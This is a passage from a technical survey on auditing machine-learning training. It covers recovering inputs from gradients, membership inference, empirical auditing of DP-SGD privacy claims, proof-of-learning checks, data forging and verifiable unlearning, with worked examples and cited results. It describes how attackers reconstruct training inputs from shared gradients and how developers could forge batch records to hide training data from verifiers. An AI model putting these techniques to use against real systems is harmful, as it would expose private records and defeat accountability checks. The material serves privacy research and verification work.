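4. Score the examples in those batches at the checkpoints around the interval. For a model trained with Adam, divide the gradient of the measure by the saved typical gradient sizes before taking inner products. If the interval is too long to score in full, start with texts on related subjects and a random sample of the rest.
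5. Score the same examples against a few unrelated answers. Those that rank high for everything probably just have large gradients.
6. Read the highest-scoring examples and group those that make the same claim, since removing only one of them may have no effect.
7. Return to the checkpoint before the change and continue training without the suspected group. Do the same without a random group of equal size, and repeat both with several random seeds. If the bad answer disappears only when the suspected group is missing, there is good evidence that the group contributed to it. If it remains, other examples may teach the same error, or the model may have learned it before that checkpoint.

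## Testing whether private training is as private as claimed

### Recovering an input from its gradient

A single per-sample gradient can reveal the training input. In a fully connected layer with offsets (also called biases), an example's weight gradient is AᵀG and its offset gradient is G, so anyone who has both can recover the layer input A by dividing a column of the weight gradient by the matching nonzero entry of the offset gradient. In the running example, the first column of g_1 is (3, 6) and the gradient of the first offset is 3, so the layer input of example 1 is (1, 2). In a network's first layer, the layer input is the training example itself, such as the pixels of an image.

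Summing gradients over a batch hides some inputs but not others. Dividing the first column of g_1 + g_2, which is (1, 6), by the first offset's gradient, 3 − 1 = 2, gives (0.5, 3), which is neither example's input. But dividing the second column, (2, 0), by the second offset's gradient, 1, gives the input of example 2, because example 1 has a zero output gradient there and contributes nothing to that column. The same can happen in a wide layer whenever only one example in the batch activates an output.

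If division fails, an attacker can use gradient inversion, which means searching for inputs that would produce the observed gradient. The search is easier for text because the attacker can test each token in the vocabulary separately. Every column of AᵀG is a weighted sum of the layer's input vectors, so if the batch has fewer tokens than those vectors have dimensions, the attacker can check whether a token's input vector lies in the span of the columns. In 2024, Petrov and colleagues used this test in a method called DAGER to recover whole batches of up to 128 texts from language model gradients, so a large batch does not reliably protect the data.

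These attacks need the gradient or the update, which a server sees when several hospitals train a shared model. Someone with only the finished model sees the total of thousands of updates, but can still try to guess whether a particular record was in the training data. This is called membership inference. A correct guess can do harm by itself if, for example, all the records belong to patients with the same disease. Membership is also the least an attacker can learn, so training that hides it also hides everything else about the record.

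### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy limits how much one example can change the outcome of a randomised procedure. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any set of possible outcomes,

probability of the outcome on one dataset ≤ e^ε × (its probability on the other) + δ

Leaving δ aside, adding or removing one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. If a coin flip decides whether to include an example, an attacker who sees the outcome can guess correctly whether it was included with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

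The δ allows for rare outcomes that exceed the bound on the ratio. A procedure that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, so δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of examples. Many of the experiments below use 10⁻⁵.

DP-SGD meets the definition by clipping each example's gradient, so that one example can change the summed gradient by at most C, and then adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier. In the running example with C = 5 and σ = 1, removing example 1 moves the clipped sum by exactly 5, and the noise in that direction also has standard deviation 5. An attacker who knows everything except the noise and whether example 1 was included sees one number drawn from one of two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. For these curves, ε is about 4.4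 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Raising σ to 5 lowers ε to about 0.7.

Each update reveals a little more about the training data, and software called a privacy accountant adds up the leakage. Drawing the batches at random reduces the leakage, because the attacker doesn't know which updates used the example. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, 2020) trained small networks on pictures of clothing for 24 passes through the data. A noise multiplier of 5.02 gave a theoretical ε of 1, and a multiplier of 1.01 gave an ε of 8.

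The standard proof covers any gradients with norms up to C, any starting parameters, and an attacker who sees the model after every update. Real attackers usually have much less access, so the true leakage may be lower than the theoretical ε. Trainers would like that to be true, because adding noise reduces accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the CIFAR-10 image collection, the best private training reached only about 60% accuracy at ε near 1 and needed ε near 8 to pass 80%, while ordinary training exceeds 99%. *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine, 2025) puts VaultGemma, the best private language model of 2025, on a par with GPT-2, from 2019.

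An audit puts a lower bound on ε by running an actual attack and calculating the smallest ε that would allow its success. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that a lower bound above the claimed ε is evidence that the claim is false. If the bound is far below the claimed ε, the proof may be pessimistic, or the attack may just have been weak.

### From guesses to a lower bound

The basic audit takes five steps:

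1. Choose a dataset and a canary, such as an image with a wrong label.
2. Train many models on the dataset alone and equally many on the dataset plus the canary, with fresh noise each time.
3. Compute each model's loss on the canary. It tends to be lower for models that trained on it.
4. Guess that the canary was present whenever the loss is below some threshold. The threshold should come from a separate set of models, because choosing it on the test models makes the guesses look better than they are.
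5. Count the true positives (the canary was there and the auditor guessed so) and the false positives (it was not there, but the auditor guessed that it was).

The definition of differential privacy, applied to the outcome "the loss is below the threshold", then gives

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If the auditor has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. The auditor can establish this bound despite missing the canary in 70% of the models trained on it, because the auditor rarely reports a canary that is absent.

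The auditor estimates both rates from a limited number of models, and so replaces the true positive rate with the lower end of its confidence interval and the false positive rate with the upper end of its interval. With 1,000 models of each kind, the rates become 27.2% and 1.8% at 95% confidence, and the bound falls from 3.4 to 2.7. With 100 of each, the bound is only 1.4.

The number of models also limits how large a lower bound on ε an audit can establish. Jagielski and colleagues calculate that with 500 models of each kind and 99% confidence, an auditor who never makes a mistake can show only that ε is at least 4.54, even if training adds no noise at all. To show in this way that ε is at least 8, an auditor would need about 16,000 models of each kind and no errors.

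Many audits get around the ceiling by assuming that the attacker's errors follow the trade-off between two bell curves, as in the one-update example. A single pair of error rates then determines the distance between the curves, which determines ε for any δ. With 30% true positives and 1% false positives, the curves are 1.8 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an ε of about 8.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The same counts gave 3.4 without this assumption, so most of the 8.8 comes from the assumed shape of the curves at unobserved error rates. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) justifies the assumption on the grounds that the direct method would need more than 100 million observations to reach the theoretical value.

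The assumption is sound for checking whether someone ran DP-SGD with every example in every update, because the theory then predicts exactly this trade-off as the attacker's limit. It is less reliable for measuring how much an arbitrary procedure leaks. Modi and colleagues give counterexamples in which making this assumption, or trying many thresholds on the same models, produces a bound that isn't formally valid.

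### A published claim that failed its audit

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues at Google (2022) audited backpropagation clipping, a published method whose code reached 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with a claimed ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than the state of the art. They made a canary by giving one test image a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, then trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it. The loss on the canary was below a threshold in 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it.

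An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of at most about 1.2 between the two rates, but the observed ratio was 28. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They said 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim at 99% confidence. They chose the image and the threshold by training thousands of other models, which they excluded from the final count.

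The cause was one of the scaling errors described earlier. The code clipped g_i / B instead of g_i, then divided by B again when calculating the noise. In the running example with C = 5, the code would set the noise as if no example could contribute more than 2.5, although example 1 contributes 3.4. With the method's batches of 4,096, the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096. The method's developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

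Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other private training code, and they suggest a check that needs no extra training. If each example can contribute at most s to the gradient of a batch of B examples, the norm of the batch gradient can't exceed B × s. The faulty code failed this check. The check can't detect faults in the noise, such as reusing the same random numbers, a bug that developers once had to fix in a privacy example for JAX. An audit can find both kinds of error even if the auditor doesn't know where to look.

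### What the auditor sees and inserts

Audits of the same training procedure can give very different results. Modi and colleagues classify audits by whether the auditor sees every intermediate model or only the final one, and by whether the auditor inserts a training example, whose gradient depends on the model, or directly inserts a gradient of their choice.

Jagielski and colleagues inserted examples into the training data and examined only the final model. A standard poisoned image, with a small white square in the corner, worked badly because clipping limits how far it can push the model. On the clothing pictures, it gave a lower bound on ε of no more than 0.11, even when training added no noise. They got better results by choosing an input along the direction in which the training data vary least, so that a small push is easier to detect. They inserted up to eight copies and divided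 the resulting bound by the number of copies, since k examples can together change the logarithm of the probability ratio by up to k × ε.

On records of shopping habits, with a theoretical ε of 4, this canary gave a lower bound of 0.46, compared with 0.04 for an earlier membership attack. Across the tests, most bounds were within a factor of about 12 of the theoretical value. Better proofs could still reduce the theoretical value, but not by another factor of 1,000 or more, as earlier refinements had done relative to the simplest analysis.

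The starting parameters mattered as much as the canary. At a theoretical ε of 8 on the clothing pictures, the bound reached 1.90 when every model started from the same parameters, but only 0.53 with ordinary random ones. A random start adds variation that helps to hide the canary. The proofs don't rely on this variation, and it is absent when training starts from a public model.

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) strengthened the audit by choosing starting parameters that help the auditor. They first trained a model without privacy on similar data, so that when private training began, ordinary examples already had small gradients and the canary, a blank image, stood out. At a theoretical ε of 10, the measured ε rose from 3.41 to 6.48 on MNIST and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10. The setting is realistic because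 many trainers fine-tune a model that somebody else supplies, and the supplier could choose its parameters to have this effect.

With 100 models of each kind, the direct method can't give a bound above about 3.3 at 95% confidence, so the figures of 6.48 and 4.96 depend on the bell-curve assumption. The threshold also came from the same models as the test. At a theoretical ε of 1, the same audit measured only 0.08 and 0.00. In a related test that trained only a network's last layer, the highest of five runs exceeded the theoretical value at ε = 1, 2 and 4. Annamalai and De Cristofaro attribute this to chance because the excess was within one standard deviation. An auditor should therefore repeat a borderline result before announcing a violation.

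An auditor who can insert gradients directly doesn't need to find an example that produces them. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* compared three designs for the inserted gradient, called a canary. The best was zero in all entries but one, with a different nonzero entry at each update. In a model with millions of parameters, the other examples contribute almost nothing to any one entry, so only the noise obscures the canary. When the auditor sees every intermediate model, the ε estimated by this kind of audit comes close to the theoretical value.

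Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, asked whether hiding the intermediate models makes training more private. Before training, their auditor chooses a canary gradient of norm C that is nonzero for only one parameter. The auditor inserts it in every update and afterwards looks only at how far that parameter has moved. Suppose there are 100 updates with a noise multiplier of 10. Ignoring the learning rate, the canary moves the parameter by 100C. The noise has a standard deviation of 10C per update, which grows with the square root of the number of updates to 100C. The bell curves with and without the canary are again one standard deviation apart, so ε is about 4.4, which is also the theoretical value for an attacker who sees all 100 models.

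Cebere and colleagues confirmed this on image classifiers, where choosing the entry at random was enough for the measured ε to match the theoretical one. In a network with only 68 parameters, the other examples interfered with the measurement, so the auditor had to simulate training first to find the entry that moved least. So if an example is in every update, publishing only the final model doesn't protect it any further in the worst case.

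When the canary enters only every fifth or every 25th update, the noise from the updates in between hides part of its effect, and the measured ε falls below the theoretical one. Cebere and colleagues tried to close this gap with an artificial loss function that makes all later gradients push the model further in the direction the canary moved it. This closed the gap when the batch was large compared with the noise, but not when it was small, which suggests that hiding the intermediate models does improve privacy for small batches. But the leakage still levelled off above zero, however many updates followed.

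Such gradients can sometimes be produced through an input instead of being inserted directly. Cebere and colleagues point out that a network can be maliciously designed so that a chosen input's gradient is concentrated almost entirely in one entry.

### Many canaries in a single run

Training hundreds of models is impractical for a large network. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included. If ε-differential privacy holds, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), so if 90 of 100 guesses are correct, ε is at least about ln 9 ≈ 2.2, before allowing for chance. High values of ε are again hard to establish. To show with 95% confidence that ε is at least 8, the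 auditor would need to make about 9,000 guesses without a mistake.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, get more information from the same run by using a numerical score for each canary instead of a yes-or-no guess. To compute the score, the auditor takes the inner product of every noisy batch gradient with the direction of the canary's gradient and adds up the results. The scores for included canaries form one bell curve, and those for excluded canaries form another. The auditor estimates both curves and calculates ε from the pair that gives the smallest value while remaining consistent with the data.

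On CIFAR-10 at a theoretical ε of 8, this method gave about 6.7, compared with 4.7 for an improved method of counting guesses and 3.3 for the original one. The auditor needs the noisy gradient from every update, so only a trainer checking its own code or an outsider with full access can use it. The calculation assumes that the canary's gradient always has norm C and that the other examples' gradients have no component in its direction. Single-entry canaries guarantee the first assumption, and Agrawal and colleagues tested the second experimentally.

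Ordinary canaries do much worse in a single run. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that randomly chosen images gave bounds below 0.5 at a theoretical ε of 8. Optimising the images raised the bounds severalfold under one analysis of the guesses, and less consistently under Steinke and colleagues' analysis. Annamalai and De Cristofaro doubt that their own starting parameters would combine easily with single-run audits, because their method depends on the other gradients being small, and a single-run audit would add many canaries with large ones.

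The table collects the main results. The measured values are not strictly comparable, since the audits used different models and statistics.

| Audit | Auditor sees | Auditor inserts | Theoretical ε | Measured ε | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, clothing, fixed start | Final model | Examples | 8 | 1.90 | Direct |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, MNIST, ordinary start | Final model | One example | 10 | 3.41 | Bell curves |
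| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, MNIST, worst-case start | Final model | One example | 10 | 6.48 | Bell curves |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10, worst-case start | Final model | One example | 10 | 4.96 | Bell curves |
| Cebere and colleagues, CIFAR-10, canary in every update | Final model | Gradients | Several values | About equal | Bell curves |
| Steinke and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10, single run | Every update | Gradients | 8 | 3.3 | Counted guesses |
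| Agrawal and colleagues, CIFAR-10, single run | Every update | Gradients | 8 | 6.7 | Bell curves |

### Why a low measured value does not prove privacy

Differential privacy must hold for every possible example and every possible attack, but an audit tries only a few of each. Tramèr and colleagues refuted the claim of 0.21 with their canary, but they note that failing to refute it would not have confirmed it. On CIFAR-10, Annamalai and De Cristofaro measured 0.69 with ordinary starting parameters and 4.96 with different ones, under the same theoretical bound. The first result alone might have looked like evidence of strong privacy.

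Modi and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a filter to DP-SGD that periodically removes the examples with the highest scores, such as those with the largest gradient norms in each class. The filter usually removes mislabelled canaries. With it, the standard audits based on inserted examples measured an ε close to zero, and the model lost very little accuracy.

Removing the highest-scoring examples doesn't change the theoretical ε. Suppose one dataset has examples with scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the other also contains a canary with score 8. Removing the top two leaves 5 and 3 in the first dataset and 7, 5 and 3 in the second. The canary is gone, but the datasets still differ by one example, so the usual proof applies. This works only because each score depends on just the example and the privately trained model. If the scores depended on the average of the other gradients, one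 canary could change the other examples' scores, and the remaining datasets could differ by more than one example.

The example with score 7 now stays in training only if the canary was there. An auditor who tests only for the canary won't notice this. Modi and colleagues checked whether the filter exposed other examples in this way and found none that leaked as much as a canary does in unfiltered training. They also designed canaries to evade the filter, and the measured ε was still lower than without the filter. They leave open whether the filtered method really leaks less or whether current audits miss some of the leakage. A trainer who reports an audit result should therefore also report the theoretical ε, the type of canary, the auditor's access and the number of models.

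Abdelghafar and colleagues try to avoid relying on particular attacks by scoring the gradients themselves. Their measure, gradient uniqueness, is high if an example's gradient stands out from those of the other examples. The full calculation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so in their experiments they divide each squared entry of the gradient by the sum of the squares of the same entry in the other examples' gradients, and add up the results. In the running example, the top row of g_1 gives 9/4 + 0/4 = 2.25.

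The formula as defined counts an entry as zero when only one example affects it, even though such an entry reveals the most about that example. The bottom-left entry, for instance, is 6 in g_1 and 0 in g_2, so the calculation would otherwise divide by zero. This problem is rare in the simplified version when there are many examples. In the full version, it affects any model with more parameters than training examples, because part of each gradient then usually lies in directions that no other example shares.

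When Abdelghafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained without noise, a membership attack did little better than chance, and the model was well above DP-SGD in accuracy. But the attack dated from 2018, and their method gives the remaining examples no differential privacy guarantee. Removing the most exposed examples can also make others more exposed, so the scores need recalculating after each removal.

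## Checking which data a training step used

A developer can document a model's training data by handing over an execution trace, which lists the saved parameters at each step and the batch that the developer says produced the next ones. To check a step, a verifier such as a regulator loads the saved parameters and trains on the named batch. The step passes if the result is within a threshold distance of the next saved parameters. Jia and colleagues introduced this procedure, called proof of learning, in 2021 as a way to prove that someone had done the work of training a model. A trace that passes also looks like evidence of which data the developer used.

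In the running example with η = 0.01, the update is −0.005 × (1, 2; 6, 0). If the trace lists examples 1 and 2, the verifier should find that the top-left weight fell by 0.005 and the bottom-left weight by 0.03.

A single step is almost exactly reproducible if the trace also records the learning rate, the optimiser's running averages and the state of the random number generator. The trace must also begin with random parameters, because otherwise the developer could train on a disputed book before starting the record. Repeating the whole run and comparing the final models would not work. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two honest runs from different random starting parameters end with different and equally valid models. Even from the same start, rounding differences build up over thousands of steps.

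### Different batches with nearly the same update

People have several reasons to dispute what is in a trace. An author may suspect that a developer trained on a pirated book, and European data protection law lets people withdraw personal data. Removing an example's influence from a trained model is called unlearning. Retraining without the example is the reliable method, but it takes a lot of computation, so researchers have also proposed adjusting the parameters until they resemble those of a retrained model.

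Thudi, Jia and colleagues objected in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that different data can lead to the same parameters. For example, the gradients (1, 0; 6, 0) and (0, 2; 0, 0) from the earlier sections have the same sum as g_1 and g_2. Layer inputs (1, 6) and (1, 0) with output gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2) would produce them. A developer who put those two examples in the trace would pass the check without having trained on either.

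Replacing a batch in this way is called data forging. Thudi and colleagues' attack uses random search. For each batch that contains the unwanted example, the developer assembles many candidate batches from other examples in the dataset and keeps the one whose update is closest to the recorded one. The model doesn't change, but the developer can now claim that it was never trained on the example or that it has unlearned it.

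Thudi and colleagues also proved that if two datasets come from the same distribution, the chance that a batch from one can stand in for a batch from the other approaches 1 as the batches grow. This is because the average gradient of a large batch is close to the average over the whole distribution, whichever examples are in it. But the convergence is slow, since the typical distance between the average gradients of two random batches is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Making that distance 10,000 times smaller takes batches 100 million times as large.

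Thudi and colleagues' conclusion about unlearning doesn't depend on how well the search works. Suppose two people contribute identical photographs and one of them asks for deletion. A model trained on the remaining copy could have the same parameters as before, so we can't tell from the parameters whether the developer complied. They conclude that a developer can make auditable claims only about the procedure it ran, and that an outsider has to be able to inspect that procedure.

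### How large the errors are

A forged batch that gives nearly the same update is only useful if the verifier tolerates the difference. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, set this up as a game:

1. The verifier trains a model, saves every checkpoint, and picks a step at random.
2. The forger, who has the full trace and dataset, supplies a replacement batch for that step. It must differ from the original in at least one example, and every example must be valid. An image, for instance, needs whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and a label naming one class.
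3. The verifier recomputes the step with the replacement batch on its own hardware.
4. The forger wins if the result is within the threshold of the saved parameters.

A sensible threshold is about as large as the error in recomputing an honest step. That error exists because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In float32, the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Software usually picks the fastest routine for each operation by running quick speed tests on the GPU (auto-tuning), and different routines add in different orders.

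Suliman and colleagues trained four models: a small network of 1,601 parameters on tabular data, an image classifier of 61,706 parameters called LeNet on MNIST digits, a transformer of 657,758 parameters on film reviews, and a larger image classifier of 5.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10. They recomputed each step ten times and recorded the largest error. For LeNet with batches of 100, on two types of Nvidia GPU, the errors had these orders of magnitude:

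| Setting | Recomputed on the same type of GPU | Recomputed on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic settings | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic settings fix the order of the additions on a given GPU, but another GPU may use a different order. In this test, the settings increased the error across GPUs, so they help only if the verifier has matching hardware. Batch size changed the error by a factor of ten at most, and the error had no clear relation to model size. The transformer had the largest float32 errors, up to 10⁻⁶. Training in 16-bit formats increased the error more. LeNet's largest error rose to 9 × 10⁻⁶ with float16 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ with bfloat16, and the larger image classifier's error reached 6 × 10⁻⁴ with bfloat16.

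They then ran the published forging attacks on these traces. The random search of Thudi and colleagues performed about as well as a later attack that swaps in the most similar example of the same class.

| What the forger replaced | Precision | Forging error compared with the largest honest error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | float32 or float16 | At least 10,000 times as large |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times as large |
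| One example in 2,000 | float32 | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times as large |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | From about equal to 10 times as large |

Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect the existing attacks. The evidence supports this well for whole batches, at least on models of this size. The evidence is much weaker for a single example in bfloat16, and deletion requests and copyright complaints are often about a single example.

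### Why some examples are easier to replace

If the forger swaps example i for example j and leaves the rest of the batch alone, the error is

distance = (η / B) × norm of (g_i − g_j)

The experiments used η = 0.01. With B = 100, an error of 10⁻⁸ requires two gradients that differ by no more than 0.0001. At LeNet's bfloat16 error of 7 × 10⁻⁵, the gradients can differ by up to 0.7, and such a pair is far easier to find.

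The norm of g_i − g_j is at most the sum of the norms of g_i and g_j, so two examples with very small gradients can always replace each other, however different they look. Gradients are usually small on examples the model already handles well. Suliman and colleagues found that, in both LeNet and the transformer, examples with lower loss had smaller forging errors. The pixel distance between images had no such relation to the error.

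Forging is therefore easiest late in training, after the model has learned the example. But in ordinary training an example comes up once in every pass through the data, and the forger must replace it each time. A verifier who suspects that a particular example was used should concentrate on the early passes, when its gradient was probably large and a good substitute is hard to find. An example whose gradient was small throughout is easier to hide, though it also changed the model little. That small effect may be a good defence against a claim that the example shaped the model, but someone who never agreed to its use can still object.

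### Choosing a threshold without the original hardware

Suppose a verifier with an RTX 4090 measures an error of 10⁻⁸ for honest LeNet training and uses that as the threshold. If the developer trained on a Tesla V100, an honest trace can have an error of 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ if both sides used deterministic settings, so the verifier would reject an honest developer.

Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ solves this and still catches a forged batch in which every example is different, because the error there is at least 10⁻⁴. But it also makes the replacement of a single example harder to detect. With batches of 100, the gradients of the original example and its replacement can now differ by up to 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

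The developer should therefore have to record the type of GPU, the software versions, the precision and the auto-tuning setting. The verifier can then rent the same hardware, or train a similar model on several types of GPU and measure the errors between them. Comparing steps with one another may also help. An honest trace from unfamiliar hardware should have errors of roughly similar size throughout, so a few steps with much larger errors would deserve attention even if they pass. Nobody seems to have tested how well this comparison works.

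In 2023, Baluta and colleagues argued for accepting no error, because the calculation is deterministic given the original hardware, software and random seeds, so any difference suggests cheating. They also proved that the existing attacks cannot produce exactly the same gradient on the models used in earlier papers. Suliman and colleagues consider this too strict as a general rule, because the original hardware is often unavailable. Their own test nevertheless supports the claim that the calculation is deterministic, since deterministic settings on the same type of GPU gave an error of exactly zero. Zero tolerance is the better standard where a developer can keep the hardware and software, as might be reasonable for a medical model. It detects the replacement of a single example in bfloat16, which a looser threshold can miss. The developer has to plan for it before training and give up the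 speed that auto-tuning provides.

### Batches with exactly the same gradient

A check with zero tolerance would fail if a forger could find a different batch with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues argue that this is impossible for a batch of one in a fully connected network with offsets. The division from the previous section recovers the input from the first layer's gradients, and the last layer then determines the label. Their proof omits the case where the first layer's output gradient is zero. In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, two images have identical gradients if they share a label and activate no unit in the first layer. Such images should be rare when the layer has many units.

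In larger batches, changes to different examples can cancel, leaving the summed gradient the same. Take a model with one output, weights (1, −1), and two images of two pixels each, (100, 50) and (20, 30). Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is 1 for both images. Adding 5 to both pixels of the first image and subtracting 5 from both pixels of the second gives (105, 55) and (15, 25). The outputs are still 50 and −10, so the summed weight gradient is still (120, 80).

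Suliman and colleagues apply the same idea to whole networks. The changes to the inputs must preserve every output of the first layer and every entry of its weight gradient, which gives a system of linear equations. For 32 MNIST images of 784 pixels and a first layer of 8 units, there are 25,088 pixels to adjust and 6,528 equations, so there are infinitely many solutions. One of them gave an error of about 10⁻⁷. With 100 images and 100 units, there are 78,400 pixels and 88,400 equations, so the argument no longer guarantees a solution. In general, the argument requires a first layer narrower than both the batch and the input.

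The solutions usually contain fractional or out-of-range pixel values, which the rules of the game forbid. Whole numbers worked in the two-pixel example because the output gradients were equal. With output gradients of 0.3127 and −0.0841, no whole-number changes within the pixel range would cancel exactly. Suliman and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible even for simple linear models. A verifier must still check that the examples are valid, and this check is weaker for data such as sensor readings, which can take almost any value.

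Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculate how much of the space of possible examples a forger could use. For linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of examples whose gradient matches a target within some tolerance shrinks in proportion to the tolerance, and much faster once the tolerance is small enough. For more general models, the volume is at most of the order of

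tolerance^((d − r) / 2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r is the number of directions in which changing the example hardly affects the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They extend the result to batches.

So someone who draws examples at random will almost never find a forgery, but a forger can find the rare examples that work by solving equations, as Suliman and colleagues did. Dixit and colleagues expect such examples to look unnatural and suggest that verifiers test whether the named batches resemble ordinary data. The calculation also assumes continuous data, while text and digital images are discrete, so we can't infer from it how many valid forgeries exist.

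### Committing to the record and checking a sample

Data forging usually happens after training, in response to a complaint. A developer can rule out such later forgery by publishing a cryptographic hash of each batch and checkpoint during the run. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, so a batch replaced later would no longer match its published hash. A developer who plans to forge from the start can still search for a substitute batch at every step and publish the hash of the substitute, but this takes extra compute throughout training, and the developer must know in advance which examples to hide.

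Nguyen and colleagues build their verification scheme on such commitments. The developer publishes one hash for each pass through the data, and the verifier recomputes randomly chosen segments of 50 steps. If a share s of the run is fabricated and the verifier checks k segments, the fabrication goes undetected with probability at most (1 − s)^k. When 10% of the run is fabricated, this bound is 35% for ten segments and falls below 5% for 29. In the tests, 31% to 49% of runs with 10% fabricated passed a check of ten segments. The verifier also trains a reference model, partly to calibrate the tolerance, so verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation in total as retraining.

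The formula can also be used to estimate the chance of finding a single hidden example. One image classifier in the study had 83 segments and made 25 passes through the data, so a hidden image would appear in about 25 segments. Ten random segments would include at least one of these about 98% of the time. However, the image is detected only if the recomputed segment fails the check. Convolutions on a GPU are not exactly reproducible, and the tolerance for these classifiers ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the parameters had moved, so replacing one image in a batch of 128 would probably pass. The scheme caught every run in which at least 10% of the labels were wrong, but Nguyen and colleagues did not directly test data from outside the declared dataset.

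Measuring the error relative to the distance moved does help against some attacks on proof of learning. These attacks invent a trace whose checkpoints lie closer together than the threshold. They use data with almost no gradient, or a tiny learning rate, so that any batch seems to lead from one checkpoint to the next. With a relative measure, the error at the invented checkpoints would be large compared with the tiny distance that real training covers.

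### Proofs that keep the data private

A developer unwilling to show a verifier its data or parameters can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the prescribed training steps lead from one to the other. The proof uses arithmetic in which the order of additions doesn't affect the result, so the verifier doesn't have to allow for rounding error. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this approach to fine-tuning language models, with proofs tied to the origin of the data.

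Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *zkUnlearner* why a correct proof may not be enough for unlearning. A developer who has to retrain without a certain example can choose batches of permitted data whose gradients imitate the old updates, and so arrive at nearly the old model. The proof would still be correct, since the developer really did train on those batches. They propose selecting the batches with a verifiable random function, which produces random-looking numbers along with a proof that the developer didn't choose them. (The next section covers choosing real examples to steer a live training run.)

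Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example. Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore have the developer prove how similar each example's update is to the deleted example's, so that close matches can be flagged. Their method deletes an example by multiplying its contribution to the gradient by 0, and keeps the others by multiplying theirs by 1. Later rounds of unlearning cannot change a 0 back to a 1.

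Trusted hardware is another option. In *Proof of Unlearning*, Weng, Yao and colleagues (2022) run the training inside a protected area of an Intel processor, which signs a statement of what code it executed. They divide the data among several smaller models so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected ones, which earlier work had found to be 2.45 to 4.63 times as fast as retraining everything. Their scheme also covers a simpler fraud, in which a company deletes the data from a copy of the model and keeps serving the original. But widely used versions of the processor left programs only about 94 MB of protected memory, and a later version 188 MB. That is far too little for a large model, so most of the data and parameters must stay outside, with integrity checks. Weng and colleagues say their definitions prevent forging, while Wang, Wu and colleagues reply that the developer can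 still choose the batches.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training still take a very long time to generate. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite about 15 minutes of proving time per update for the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 10,000 updates would take 104 days to prove. Proofs of differentially private training can take around 100 hours even on CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model with current techniques.

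In the easier proof they propose, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. With texts of 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Such a proof can confirm that the model has an unusually low loss on a disputed text, which is a sign of memorisation. It can't establish which data the developer used, because the model may have learned the same content from quotations or reviews, or may have trained on the text without memorising it.

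### Large language models

Nobody has tested forging on a model nearly as large as a modern language model. The largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, and their transformer had about 658,000. Nguyen and colleagues used models with at most about 500,000.

Several features of large training runs make forgery harder to detect. Training in bfloat16 is common, and that is the format in which honest and forged errors were closest in the small models. A batch may contain thousands of texts, so replacing one changes the average gradient less than replacing one example in a hundred. Adding up gradients across machines introduces more rounding differences, and nobody has published measurements of the honest error across thousands of GPUs. Web text also contains many near-copies, which make good substitutes.

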